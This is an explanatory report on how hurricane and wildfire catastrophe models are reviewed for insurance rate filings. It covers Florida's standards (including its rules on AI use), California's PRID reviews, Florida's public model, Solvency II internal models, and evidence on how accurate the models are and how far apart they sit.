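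The other two new standards deal with AI, which the Commission defines as machine learning models that process and generate text, code, data, images, audio or video. Standard G-3 covers AI in the storm, damage and financial parts of the hurricane model. The company must document its AI policy and every use of AI, including how it collected the data, trained the AI model and measured the AI model's effectiveness. It must also record whether each AI model is in-house, proprietary or open source.

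CI-2 covers AI that helps with software engineering. The company needs a written policy that lists acceptable and prohibited uses, describes how staff check the output for errors, and makes particular people responsible. Staff must complete training on the policy and immediately report malfunctions, misuse and breaches. The experts will review the training data, the test data and the checks on output.

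Neither standard bans AI outright or sets a score that an AI model must reach. This may not matter much for AI inside the hurricane model, because a damage equation produced by machine learning still has to meet V-1 and all the other standards. The standards are harder to apply to commercial coding assistants. A company that rents one probably can't show the experts the assistant's training data, because the developer keeps it secret, and the Commission doesn't explain what it would accept instead. The company could perhaps rely on the tests it already has to run on software and models from outside suppliers.

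The public may not learn much from the new standards. G-3 has four audit items but no disclosures, so a company can publish only a general statement of compliance and leave the details of AI in its storm and damage calculations for the visit and the closed meeting. CI-2 has one disclosure, a description of how the company uses AI to help with software engineering.

### What the Commission means by "accurate"

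Florida law requires the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to decide whether models are accurate or reliable, but doesn't define either word, so the Commission wrote its own definitions. A model is accurate if it meets the Commission's standards, and reliable if it consistently produces statistically similar results "without inherent or known bias". The Commission adds that accuracy "cannot necessarily mean" that a model conforms exactly to known facts, because that would contradict the nature of modeling.

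This makes some sense, because nobody can observe the true loss cost of a house in Miami or check a 1-in-100-year loss against a few decades of claims. Even a model with perfect probabilities would not match the losses from a particular storm. The Commission can check whether the company used good data and sound methods, and whether the results pass tests like those above. Its finding applies only to the data and research available at the time.

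But the definition is circular. The first standard, G-1, requires the model to project "accurate and reliable" loss costs. If "accurate" means meeting the standards, this requirement adds nothing to the others. And if the standards didn't cover an important source of error, a model with that error would still be accurate by definition.

The word "accurate" is also likely to mislead people outside the Commission. A homeowner who hears that the state has found a model accurate may reasonably think somebody has shown that its loss costs are close to the truth. Yet two accepted models can give quite different loss costs for the same house. The Commission reviews each model separately, so it doesn't have to decide which is closer.

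The Legislature describes a more modest purpose in the Florida Statutes: "immediate and continuing improvement in the sophistication of actuarial methods". A review against published standards can show that a company's methods are sophisticated and up to date. Determining whether accepted models also predict losses well requires evidence from real storms.

### When the accepted model turns out to be different

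The Commission accepts one version of a model, on named software platforms and with specific settings. If a company later discovers that the model its clients are using differs from the accepted version, it must report the difference without delay and explain it, as it would an error found during a review. It also sends the main loss tables from both the accepted and corrected versions. The Commission's chair and at least three of the experts check the size of the difference, which determines what happens next.

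| | Loss cost in any ZIP Code | Probable maximum loss for any return period | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | No change | No change | The company documents the difference and acceptance continues |
| Type II | Changes by no more than 1% | Changes, but not in the third significant digit after rounding | The company has 14 days to revise the model, and the Commission reviews it |
| Type III | Changes by more than 1% | Changes in the third significant digit | The Commission suspends acceptance at once, and the company has 60 days to revise the model |

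A difference is Type III if it exceeds either limit. Suppose the accepted version gives a loss cost of $4.00 per $1,000 in one ZIP Code, and the corrected version gives $4.03. The change is 0.03/4.00, or 0.75%, so it is Type II. If the corrected figure is $4.06, the change is 1.5% and the difference is Type III, even if the loss costs everywhere else in Florida stay the same. On a $300,000 house, that 1.5% change would raise the expected loss from $1,200 a year to $1,218.

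The 1% limit controls how far a model may depart from the version the experts examined. It does not measure that version's accuracy. Eighteen dollars can therefore be enough to suspend a model, even though nobody knows the true loss cost to within 1%. The Commission accepted Verisk's last regular update, which raised the statewide average by 8.1%, but the experts had examined those changes.

The rule for probable maximum loss is less consistent. For example, a loss of $52.34 billion rounds to 52.3. If the corrected figure is $52.26 billion, the loss has changed by $80 million but still rounds to 52.3, so the change is Type II. If the corrected figure is $52.36 billion, the loss has changed by only $20 million but now rounds to 52.4, so the change is Type III. A percentage limit would have avoided this inconsistency.

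If a company misses the 14-day deadline for a Type II difference, the Commission suspends the model until it has reviewed the revision. If it misses the 60-day deadline for a Type III difference, the Commission withdraws its acceptance, though the company can appeal. A revised model that passes keeps the original expiry date. If the only mistakes are in the published submission, the company sends corrections, and the chair checks them with at least three experts.

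These rules put a company in an awkward position, because reporting a serious error immediately suspends its own model. The experts may find the error at the next review, and they can trigger a suspension too. Until then, the Commission depends largely on the company to look for such errors and report them.

### Planned updates

Companies also change their models on purpose. Suppose a company updates the Texas part of a package that covers several states. The package gets a new version number, but the company can keep its Florida acceptance if the Florida losses don't change at all. A senior officer, an actuary, a statistician and a computer scientist sign a certificate that the versions are equivalent for Florida, and the chair reviews it with at least three experts. The company doesn't have to submit the loss tables that would demonstrate the equivalence unless the chair asks for them.

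The Commission can approve an update to the platform, the software on which insurers run the model, within a week. *Moody's releases Version 25 of North Atlantic Hurricane Models for insurance applications* (Mixides, 2025) reports that the Commission approved that model on June 12, 2025. On June 20, Moody's asked the Commission to extend the approval to a newer release of Risk Modeler, one of its platforms. Sean Martin, the acting chair, consulted two of the experts and agreed six days later. Moody's made the same request for the next release on July 29 and received an answer on August 4.

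In both letters, Martin (2025) lists the company's update letter and signed certificate as the material he assessed. His assessment therefore seems to have relied mostly on Moody's own tests. That is probably reasonable for a minor software release, since the build number of the model itself did not change. The rules even let a company use an updated platform for up to 60 days before the chair replies.

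The requirements are more exact when a company submits several platforms together for a full review. Loss costs must match to the third decimal place, so $4.000 on one platform and $4.001 on another would not be equivalent. Probable maximum losses may differ by up to 0.5%.

Two kinds of planned update may change Florida losses. The first updates ZIP Code data and can move the points that represent groups of homes, as it did in Gulf and Franklin counties. For these updates, the Commission can accept a change of more than 1% if it follows logically from the new geography. The second keeps a company's hurricane and flood models consistent with each other. The chair can approve minor differences in losses after consulting the experts, but significant ones go to the full Commission.

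Other improvements that affect Florida losses have to wait for the next full review. Suppose a hurricane in September 2027 shows that a model badly underestimates damage to a certain kind of roof. On the Commission's usual timetable, the company could submit an improved model in November 2028 and get a vote in mid-2029. Until then, insurers using the model would have to file rates based on the old damage equations, because the law forbids them to adjust the results themselves.

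### Expiry and the next edition

Acceptance under the 2023 standards ends on November 1, 2027, and under the 2025 standards on November 1, 2029. A company that wants insurers to keep using its model in Florida filings must therefore have it reviewed about every two years, even if the company has not improved it.

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology revises its standards in every odd-numbered year. It revised them annually until 2009, when the Legislature changed the schedule. With each revision, the Commission can require newer evidence, such as claims from the 2024 hurricanes and land-cover data from 2021 or later, and companies have about a year to comply. The Commission can also announce some requirements early. For 2027, it plans to consider requiring software that lets a reviewer move directly between a requirement, the code that implements it and the tests,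 though it expects to apply this only to new code.

Outsiders can also propose changes to the standards. At least ten business days before the meeting, they must submit the exact wording they want and state the problem it would solve. The relevant chair then decides whether the members will consider the proposal. A homeowners' group with a general complaint about modeled rates would struggle to meet these conditions, while the modeling companies employ people who know the standards in detail.

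## How else can a confidential risk model be reviewed?

In Florida, outside critics can comment on a hurricane model but can't see its confidential details. California lets them attend the confidential sessions if they sign a nondisclosure agreement. Florida also pays for a hurricane model built mainly by universities, and European supervisors inspect the models that insurers use to calculate how much capital they need. Each of these arrangements lacks something the Commission's review provides.

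### California's Model Advisor

California insurers need the state's approval to change their rates. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, the public may inspect whatever insurers give the insurance commissioner for this purpose. Until December 2024, the state made insurers project wildfire losses from past claims, although every other state allowed catastrophe models, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Reform made real*. The commissioner, Ricardo Lara, then allowed the models on the condition that insurers commit to selling more policies in areas with high wildfire risk.

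Lara's regulations created the pre-application required information determination (PRID) to protect the modeling companies' secrets. An official called the Model Advisor examines a model in confidence and specifies which information about it must accompany a rate application. The information becomes public only if an insurer files an application that relies on the model. The California Department of Insurance's *PRID Procedure Q&A* (2025) points out that the modeling company therefore controls whether disclosure happens. Presumably the company can prevent it by refusing to let insurers use the model in California filings.

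California's review is voluntary. The fire engineer Wittasek explains in *The First PRID* that an insurer may use an unreviewed model if it files everything on the Department's checklist for wildfire models. The insurer must therefore disclose more than it would for a reviewed model. Florida doesn't allow insurers to use unaccepted models in rate filings.

Anyone may ask to take part, but only within five business days after the public notice. The Advisor can hire consultants, hear expert testimony and require the company to answer questions. The record must normally close within ninety business days of the confidentiality order, and the determination is due fifteen business days later.

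### Verisk's wildfire model

Verisk was the first company to complete the process. Its model simulates how fires of more than 100 acres spread, based on fuel, terrain and wind, and estimates damage from flame length. The company submitted version 4.0.0 on January 2, 2025, with support from the insurers Nationwide, Allstate and USAA.

*Initiation of PRID Procedure* (Voss, 2025) lists the ten outside participants admitted by Kara Voss, the Model Advisor: four people from a Stanford climate and energy program, Lloyd Dixon of the research institute RAND, and five people from Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that opposed the new regulations. One of the five was Harvey Rosenfield, who wrote Proposition 103. Participants had to submit a nondisclosure agreement or propose a protective order, explain how they would avoid duplicating each other's work, and state any commercial interest in the model.

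The review opened on February 20 and ended on July 24. The California Department of Insurance's *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025) describes 13 sessions with Verisk and the participants. Verisk gave an overview, demonstrated the model as a user would see it, and explained how the model generates fires, estimates damage and applies policy terms, and how Verisk manages its software. Participants could ask questions and comment during these explanations. Verisk also provided confidential documents, including its methods, records of the model's inputs and outputs, and its version control procedures.

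The Advisor also set test cases, giving Verisk instructions and input data to find out how the modeled losses responded to vegetation, features of the building and its parcel, and policy terms. She concluded that the results "logically align" with what Verisk had disclosed about its methods and validation. Because she chose the cases, Verisk couldn't select only favorable ones. But under the Department's procedure, the company runs the tests and hands over the output, whereas Florida's experts watch the model run under their control. Like Florida's tests on imaginary houses, these tests can't show that the modeled losses are the right size.

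The public notice is two pages long, while the Florida experts' report on Verisk's hurricane model is 93. The notice contains no test results. It says the required information "establishes the model meets applicable regulatory standards". Those standards call for established methods and the best available science, including on how homeowners and communities can reduce their risk.

The determination lasts four years, twice as long as acceptance in Florida, unless Verisk substantively changes the model. The longer period saves work, but it lets insurers rely until July 2029 on a version that predates the Los Angeles wildfires, which began five days after Verisk submitted version 4.0.0. The fires destroyed more than 16,000 structures and cost insurers an estimated $30 billion to $35 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *California Department of Insurance Completes Final Review of Wildfire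 Model* (2025). If Verisk uses claims from the fires to improve its damage equations, it will probably need another determination. Florida, by contrast, requires companies to test each new submission against recent hurricanes.

### Later reviews and the first rate filings

Karen Clark's company was next, on July 31, 2025. The California Department of Insurance's *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025) for its model describes nearly the same process, with ten sessions. However, both outside organizations that the Advisor had admitted withdrew, and the notice doesn't explain why. Only the company and the Advisor took part in the sessions. Moody's announced in August that its model had also completed the review.

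Cotality, formerly CoreLogic, had less success. Its review began on March 3, 2025, and the Advisor ended it on May 30, after seeing the overview and demonstration and starting to review how the model represents fires. The California Department of Insurance's *Declination to Specify Required Model Information* (2025) explains that no set of information could show that this version met the standards. It also notes that Cotality released the model in 2022, so the science may have been out of date. Insurers could still use the model if they made public any information about it that the commissioner required.

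Cotality tried again with a newer version, and this review opened on January 5, 2026. The California Department of Insurance's *Initiation of PRID Procedure* (2026) lists five outside participants, three from an insurance agency and two from a community wildfire-safety group. Nobody from Stanford, RAND or Consumer Watchdog took part. The department's *Insurance Model Advisor and Pre-Application Required Information Determination Procedure* page listed the review as current, with no determination yet. In August, Intelligent Insurer's *Third time lucky?* (2026) reported that Cotality was back with a new model for "yet another attempt", which suggests that the second attempt had failed too.

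Money may be one reason critics have stopped taking part. In ordinary California rate cases, insurers can have to pay the costs of consumer groups that contribute. Consumer Watchdog asked for compensation in these reviews too, but the Advisor ruled that participants could seek it only after the state had resolved a later rate application that relied on the model. Wittasek gives the example of a lawyer who puts $200,000 of work into a review and may wait two years for payment, or never receive it.

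Ten home insurers had sought rate increases under the new rules by September 2026, according to Balber (2026) in *Lara Black Box Model Rules Generate $571 Million in Rate Hikes*, written for Consumer Watchdog. Any of these applications that relied on a reviewed model should have made the required information public, so California is probably now providing the disclosure it promised. Balber's headline compares the $571 million with only 12,000 new policies, or about $47,000 each. That per-policy figure is a poor measure because the increases would also cover expected losses on existing policies. But Sumagaysay (2026), in *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies*, also reported that insurers were selling few policies in high-risk areas.

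### The dispute over nondisclosure agreements

Commenting on a draft of the regulations, Consumer Watchdog (2024) argued that Proposition 103 doesn't allow a confidential review at all. It said that anything a company gives the Model Advisor already counts as "information provided to the commissioner", and so must be public. It cited a 2004 California Supreme Court decision, which it reads as allowing no exceptions.

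The Department treats the Advisor and the commissioner as separate recipients. In its guidance, it tells companies to address their petitions to the Advisor, "not the Commissioner", and it noted in a letter to Cotality that the commissioner had received no information about the model. This distinction seems weak, since the Advisor works in the commissioner's own department. The Department argues more convincingly that confidentiality allows a rigorous review with public participation while preventing "unnecessary disclosure of proprietary information", and that the required information becomes public once it could affect somebody's premium.

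Consumer Watchdog replies that participation isn't worth much if participants can't use what they learn. If its experts found a serious flaw during a review, the agreement could stop them from raising it when an insurer later used the model to justify a rate increase, or even from telling the head of their own organization. The group expected companies to be especially protective of the weight a model gives each risk factor, because competitors could use the weights to copy the model. But homeowners need those weights to understand their premiums.

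This objection is weaker if the flaw shows up in the required information, because anyone can point it out after an insurer files. If the flaw shows up only in the other confidential documents, a participant may know that a rate is wrong but be unable to say why. Florida avoids this problem by never showing critics the documents, which is hardly better for homeowners. However, its Commission members can act on a secret flaw by voting against the model.

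Another objection is that the California review doesn't decide whether a model is good. In its explanation of the draft, quoted by Consumer Watchdog, the Department wrote that a PRID "is not an order or decision that the model is actually reliable". That is hard to reconcile with a notice that a model meets the regulatory standards, and insurers and homeowners are likely to remember the notice. In its comments on an earlier draft, Consumer Watchdog (2024) pointed to Florida as the better example because it has an independent commission and 174 pages of standards.

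The group also quotes Dag Lohmann, who runs the modeling company KatRisk. He wrote that several modelers could build wildfire models from the same published research, fit them reasonably well to past fires, and still project average losses that differ by a factor of two or three. A regulator that required good science still wouldn't know which of those models to believe. The Department has since published its checklist and begun setting test cases, so reviews are more demanding than the draft suggested, but the Department still doesn't publish results that would let people compare the models.

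The rules may soon change. Jane Kim, a consumer advocate who campaigned for more transparency from insurers, won the November 2026 election to succeed Lara and plans to review his reforms, according to *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms* (Jergler, 2026). The state has also taken up Consumer Watchdog's preferred solution, a public wildfire model. The Department of Insurance's *Timeline of the California Public Wildfire Model* shows that the Legislature passed a law for one in 2025 and the Department began looking for a university to lead the work in March 2026. Florida has had a public hurricane model since 2007.

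### Florida's public hurricane model

Florida International University leads the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model. The other contributors include an actuarial firm in Miami and researchers from the University of Florida, Florida State University, the Florida Institute of Technology, the University of Missouri-Kansas City and the federal government's hurricane research laboratory. State law requires insurers to give the team claims data on request.

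The state's insurance regulator uses the public model to check rate filings based on private models. If a private model produces much higher loss estimates for the same houses, the regulator can ask why. Insurers can also use the public model in their filings. Citizens, the state-backed insurer, must consider it when setting windstorm rates and may combine its results with those of private models.

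The model is public mainly in the sense that the researchers describe its method in journals and in their submission to the Commission. People can't download the model and try it on their own houses. Clients send the team lists of insured properties, and the team runs the model for them. The claims data that each insurer supplies remain confidential, so part of the evidence is still hidden.

The researchers also publish tests. Consumer Watchdog cites a 2022 paper by Tao and colleagues in which 51% of actual losses were higher than the modeled ones and 49% were lower. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how large the errors were. A model that was $1 million too high half the time and $10 million too low the other half would also have an even split, yet it would badly underestimate total losses.

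The public model goes through the same review as the private ones. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology listed four deficiencies in the submission, one more than for Verisk, before the Professional Team visited from May 27 to 29, 2025. The Commission's report includes the usual questions about odd assumptions, such as the model's treatment of every manufactured home as a single-wide. The researchers argued that a home twice as large and twice as valuable would suffer about twice as much damage, so the loss per $1,000 of value would be about the same.

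Other answers are less reassuring. New storm data raised the average statewide loss cost by 4.2%, but a change in assumed roof ages lowered it by 3.5%. The model assumes that owners have replaced any roof more than 25 years old, so as time passed, it applied the lower damage estimates for new roofs to more homes. The public report doesn't record any evidence that the owners had replaced them.

Some of the model's evidence is old. The researchers had not changed the damage calculation for personal residential property since the version submitted under the 2017 standards. They estimated repair costs from 2008 prices and had not checked their predictions of damage to interiors and utilities against damage observed after 2004. Old prices may do little harm if the team compares them with building values from the same period, but the lack of newer observations is harder to excuse because Hurricanes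 Irma, Michael and Ian have struck since then. The Commission accepted the model along with the other five in the round.

The public model's team depends on public money and partly on students, who made up seven of the eight new members whose résumés the experts reviewed. A private company can use license fees to pay for a larger permanent staff. Publishing the method makes problems easier for outsiders to find, but someone still has to fund the fixes. A public model also doesn't reveal how the private ones work, so Florida still needs the Commission.

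### Capital models under Solvency II

Solvency II, the European Union's insurance law, has applied since 2016. It requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a very bad year. The requirement is the smallest amount x for which

P(loss over the next year > x) ≤ 0.005,

where the loss is the fall in the value of the insurer's assets minus its liabilities. An insurer can calculate x with a standard formula, or it can use its own internal model if its national supervisor approves.

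The approval matters because an insurer gains from a model that makes its risks look small. Ignoring premiums and reinsurance, the insurer with 10,000 identical houses in one county needs $1.2 billion to cover the severe storm if that storm has a yearly chance of 1%. If the insurer's model puts the chance at 0.3%, the storm falls within the worst 0.5% of years, which the rule excludes, and the insurer needs only the $150 million that a moderate storm would cost. Researchers have found that banks with a similar incentive biased their own models.

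The law therefore sets six tests, which the insurer must keep meeting after approval.

| Test | What the insurer must show |
|---|---|
| Use | Managers rely on the model to run the business, especially to manage risk and allocate capital |
| Statistical quality | The methods are sound, the assumptions are realistic, and the data are accurate, complete and appropriate |
| Calibration | The capital requirement protects policyholders as well as the 0.5% rule does |
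| Profit and loss attribution | The model's categories of risk explain where actual profits and losses came from |
| Validation | The insurer regularly checks the model against experience and tests its stability and sensitivity, with reviewers independent of the developers |
| Documentation | Written records cover the theory, assumptions and data, and the circumstances in which the model doesn't work well |

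An insurer would fail the use test if it showed its supervisor a model that predicted low losses but planned its business around a more pessimistic one. Managers who have to use the same model to decide which risks to take and how much reinsurance to buy have a reason to want it to be right. Florida has no real equivalent of this test. Its Commission examines the modeling company and doesn't ask whether insurers trust the model enough to use it for anything besides justifying rates.

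Many insurers license a catastrophe model from an outside company and build it into their internal model. Under Solvency II, they must still meet all of the tests, even when the outside company keeps details of its model secret. The insurer must understand the licensed model well enough to defend its use, which gives it a reason to demand information from the modeling company. This could work well for a large insurer that employs its own scientists, but a smaller one may have little bargaining power. Different supervisors may also ask different insurers about the same model.

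A supervisor has six months to decide on a complete application. Approval doesn't expire on a fixed date, but the supervisor can keep demanding information and inspecting the insurer. The insurer needs approval before making major changes to the model, but can make minor ones under a policy the supervisor has already approved. If the model stops meeting the tests, the insurer must present a plan to fix it, and if the plan fails, the supervisor can make the insurer return to the standard formula. Florida's experts, by contrast, normally see a model once every two years.

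A supervisor can also ask for the standard formula's result alongside the model's, or make the insurer run its model on a benchmark portfolio using assumptions based on outside data. The EU's insurance authority regularly uses common portfolios to study how internal models treat investment risk. If twenty insurers calculate the risk of the same investments and one result is far lower than the rest, the supervisor knows which model to examine. The comparison can't show that the other nineteen are right, since they may share the same mistake.

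The public sees very little of this. Supervisors have a legal duty of professional secrecy, and no outside critics join the review or watch a vote. Insurers must publish a yearly financial report that describes the internal model's purpose and methods and its main differences from the standard formula. A policyholder can learn from the report how much capital the insurer must hold, but not what the supervisor asked or whether the insurer answered well.

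## Has Florida's review made hurricane models more reliable?

Florida's review has probably made hurricane models better documented, and it has kept at least one poorly supported method out of rate filings. It is much harder to tell whether the review has made loss costs more accurate. Experts could find every coding mistake in a model and still miss that its storm probabilities are wrong, and two accepted models could produce the same loss estimate and both be wrong. Judging reliability therefore means looking at the errors experts find, how much accepted models differ from each other, and how well they match losses from later storms.

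### What the experts catch

The Professional Team regularly finds errors, though many of them are in the paperwork. When its experts visited Karen Clark's company (KCC) from January 30 to February 2, 2023, they were not satisfied on every standard. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *KCC Professional Team Report* (2023) describes a second review on May 2, when two experts went through the open items and new versions of two forms, one giving the model's losses for historical storms and the other its range of loss costs across Florida. The experts then marked every standard as verified. New figures in these forms could reflect a change to the model, or only a mistake in filling in the earlier versions, like the one Verisk made two years later.

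The Commission found many deficiencies that year, but most were minor. CoreLogic (now Cotality) had fifteen, according to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *CoreLogic Professional Team Report* (2023). In several places the company had pointed to its damage equations instead of answering the question. The public model had twelve, including a missing signature and a chart with six categories in its legend but only four colors, according to the Commission's *FIU Professional Team Report* (2023). By 2025 the public model's total had fallen to four, so its team may have learned to write better submissions.

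None of this shows how many errors the experts miss. They do miss some, since Verisk later found a mistake in a form that had passed the previous review. The Commission sends only one team to review a model, but it could estimate the number of missed errors by sending a second team to review the same model separately. Suppose one team found 12 errors and the other found 10, including 4 of the first team's 12. The second team would have caught a third of the errors the first team found. If it caught a third of all errors, the model had about 30, of which the two teams together found 18 and missed about 12. The real total would probably be higher, because both teams would tend to find the same easy errors.

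### A hundred acceptances

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology lists every hurricane model it has accepted under its standards from 1996 to 2023. The list has 100 acceptances across nine modeling organizations. Verisk has 21, counting those under its earlier names, and Moody's and Cotality have 20 each. The Commission can also reject a model or accept it subject to modification, but the list omits refusals and withdrawals, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate from it.

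The rejection rate is evidently low. Applied Research Associates (ARA), which has 17 acceptances, said in 2023 that its model had passed every time the company submitted it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *ARA Announces Approval of Hurricane Model by Florida Using Climate Conditioning*.

A low refusal rate, like the perfect pass rate in 2025, could result from weak scrutiny or from a thorough review that gets faults fixed before the vote. If half of all models arrived with a serious fault, the Commission would refuse none of them if the experts missed every fault, or if they caught every fault and the companies fixed them all. A more useful measure would be how often a review changes a model's loss costs. In Verisk's 2025 review, the loss costs did not change.

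Some evidence suggests that faults stop models before the vote. KCC needed its second review, and two models had difficulty winning approval in the spring of 2007. Claims Journal's *RMS Withdraws Five-Year Hurricane Model from Florida* (2007) reports that one of them, the public model, was not certified as its researchers first presented it. The Commission later accepted it under the same year's standards. The other model, from Risk Management Solutions (RMS), now part of Moody's, is the best evidence that the review can stop a model for substantive reasons.

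### The RMS five-year model

In October 2005, about six weeks after Hurricane Katrina, RMS brought four scientists together in a Bermuda hotel. St. John (2010) reconstructed the meeting in *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* for the Sarasota Herald-Tribune. RMS asked the scientists how many hurricanes would form between 2006 and 2010, how many would reach land, how many would strike the Caribbean, and how long the trend would last. They gave four different estimates, and RMS took the average. This raised the expected number of major hurricanes striking the United States from the historical average of 0.63 a year to 0.90.

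RMS assigned most of the 43% increase to Florida. Jim Elsner of Florida State University, one of the four, thought storms were shifting north toward the Carolinas and wanted to discuss where they would land. RMS's facilitator told him there wasn't time, and Elsner later said, "We were just winging it."

The new rate soon affected the whole industry. In December 2005, before RMS had released the model, the rating agency A.M. Best announced that it would use the model to judge whether insurers could survive two 100-year hurricanes in a row. Insurers together needed another $82 billion to pass.

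The Professional Team examined the model in 2007 and could not verify that RMS had met several standards. Howard Eagelfeld, a member of the Commission, told Claims Journal that the experts had concerns about how RMS chose the scientists, what it asked them, and its use of years with warm seas. RMS withdrew the model instead of requesting a second visit, then submitted a version that used the historical average. That version met all the standards in June, according to PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Revised Storm Model Gets Florida Okay* (2007).

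RMS had a reasonable argument for looking beyond the average. Hurricane activity had been high since 1995, and RMS said researchers expected it to stay high for at least another ten years. An average that included the quiet 1970s and 1980s would therefore be too low. In PropertyCasualty360's *Fla. OKs EQECAT, AIR, Delays RMS 6.0 Model* (2007), RMS called Florida's standards outdated because they limited models to that average. The Commission has since become more flexible, and in 2023 it accepted its first model that adjusts for climate conditions, from ARA. But even if RMS was right about the trend, averaging the opinions of four people it had picked was a poor way to measure it.

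Florida's politicians also wanted lower premiums. Governor Charlie Crist accused RMS of "apparent misrepresentations", according to Insurance & Technology's *RMS Faces Heat in Florida*. RMS's chief executive, Hemant Shah, later told St. John that the state was suppressing a credible view of risk to keep prices down. If he was right, the episode is better evidence of political pressure than of good auditing. But the Commission accepted models from AIR and EQECAT in the same round, and later accepted the public model, which RMS itself had said gave higher losses than any other. The researchers may have revised that model first, but these decisions aren't what one would expect from a panel that only wanted low loss estimates.

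RMS's model implied that at least 11 hurricanes would strike the United States by the end of 2010. Four did, and none hit Florida. RMS replied that one quiet period couldn't disprove its estimate, and the arithmetic partly supports that reply. Florida averages about 0.6 hurricanes a year. If they arrive independently at that rate, the chance of five years without one is e^(−3), or 5%. If the true rate was 45% higher, which is roughly what the model implied for Florida's Atlantic coast, the chance was e^(−4.35), or 1.3%. Five quiet years were unlikely at either rate, but about four times as likely at the historical one. This is modest evidence that the experts were right to object, and it is weaker if hurricanes cluster.

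In 2008, RMS asked seven experts to choose among 39 statistical and climate models by each distributing 30 tiddlywinks. The expected number of major hurricanes fell by 11%, to 0.8 a year. St. John describes this as a one-third drop in risk, but only the excess over the historical average fell by about a third, from 0.27 to 0.17. Roger Pielke, a University of Colorado professor who took part, later ranked the 39 models at random and got almost the same answer. This suggests that RMS had largely determined the result when it chose the models. In *82 Billion Prediction* (2010), Pielke urged the company to stop making near-term predictions.

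The five-year model still affected Florida premiums after it was kept out of the state's rate filings. RMS recommended it for other uses, and reinsurers in Bermuda could base their prices on it because Florida doesn't regulate them. Home insurers then passed the cost on to their customers. State Farm, for example, added $1.5 billion to its potential hurricane losses to allow for more frequent storms and had to buy more reinsurance, which led to a 47% rate increase for its Florida customers. St. John acknowledges that premiums would have risen after Katrina even without the new model.

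### How far apart are the models?

Every company runs its model on the same list of insured Florida property, supplied by the Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, and publishes the estimated losses. Outsiders can therefore compare the models even though the Commission judges each one separately. Weinkle and Pielke (2017) investigated the numbers behind Florida's hurricane rates in *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models*. A later summary of their work puts the 1-in-100-year hurricane loss between $33 billion and $192 billion across five models. That range covers the models' 95% confidence bands, so their central estimates were closer together. An insurer with 5% of those losses would need between $1.65 billion and $9.6 billion to cover its share.

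Differences in average losses also matter to homeowners. One of St. John's other articles, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Paige St. John*, cites a 2009 Florida State University study that found the choice of model could double estimated hurricane losses. She also calculated that State Farm's switch to a different model in 2010 raised its statewide estimate by 18%. For the $300,000 example house, an 18% increase would add $351 to the expected yearly loss. Yet the Commission can now suspend a model over an unapproved difference of just over 1% in one ZIP Code.

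Estimates from one company can also change a lot between reviews. According to Pielke (2012), Jessica Weinkle found that several models' probability of a Category 5 hurricane hitting Florida had doubled since earlier filings. Verisk's later update of its storm record and simulated storms changed loss costs by up to 25% in some counties. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Verisk Professional Team Report* (2025) attributes the increases to Hurricanes Ian and Nicole, which struck in 2022. It makes sense to update a model after new storms, but a county's old loss cost was very uncertain if two storms could change it that much.

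The Hurricane Catastrophe Fund deals with this disagreement by combining several models. Its chief operating officer said in Insurance Journal's *Florida Braces as RMS Model Makes Landfall* (2011) that models with similar results get the most weight and outliers get much less. This protects the fund from one bad model but not from a mistake the models share, which is possible because they all rely on much the same storm record.

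The most detailed recent comparison covers flood models, which the Commission reviews separately. In *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models*, Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm (2026) examined seven of these models. They have since reported errors in their data and methods, and the journal is reviewing a major correction, so the paper's figures may change.

They compared the models' loss costs with claims paid by the federal National Flood Insurance Program from 1978 to 2024. To make the old claims comparable, they adjusted them for inflation, home prices and the number of policies. They also left losses rarer than 1 in 150 years out of the models' averages, because the claims record contained none.

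The models used by the federal program had an average loss cost of $1.80 per $1,000, close to the $1.74 in the claims. But KatRisk's model alone gave $1.50, which is 14% too low. The comparison also depends on the years chosen, because claims since 2000 give a loss cost of $2.37, and the models' average is 24% below that.

In Florida, one of the five models was far from the others.

| Flood model | Florida loss cost per $1,000 | Property used |
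|---|---|---|
| Karen Clark & Company | $0.17 | Company's own set |
| Florida Public Flood Loss Model | $1.81 | Researchers' own set |
| Aon | $2.20 | Company's own set |
| Verisk | $2.26 | Federal program's policies |
| KatRisk | $2.75 | Federal program's policies |

The first three figures come from submissions to the Commission. Dusseau and colleagues attribute KCC's low figure partly to its damage equations. In 15 feet of inland flooding, KCC's model assumes damage of 56.8% of a building's value, compared with 72% in the public model and 73.7% in Aon's. This difference would reduce losses by only about a fifth, so unless the models differ much more in shallow water, most of the gap has other causes. KCC also uses a simpler method for storm surge, and the three sets of property aren't identical.

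Even models with similar statewide averages can differ locally. Across Florida ZIP Codes, Aon's loss costs accounted for only 47% of the variation in the public model's. In some places, one model's loss cost was almost zero and another's was almost $100 per $1,000. These differences might not matter to an insurer with customers all over the state, but they can affect the premium a homeowner pays.

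### How well do the models match real storms?

Florida's regulators ask insurers to compare their actual hurricane losses with their models' estimates. Few complied, according to articles reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes, but St. John found three that did. United Property & Casualty's model estimated twice the actual loss for Hurricane Charley and three times for Jeanne, though it came close for Frances and Katrina. Tower Hill's estimated about twice the actual losses for Frances, Ivan and Wilma and came close only once. Homesite's was too low for four of five hurricanes, by as much as 60%. All three still told regulators that they gave the models "100 percent credibility".

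These errors are large, but three insurers are not a representative sample, and the insurers may be partly at fault. After Katrina, AIR found that insurers had entered values for commercial buildings that were off by as much as 90%. An RMS official said that insurers had entered floating casinos in Biloxi, Mississippi, as concrete buildings on land. An insurer that enters bad data could get a bad estimate even from a perfect model that the Commission had accepted.

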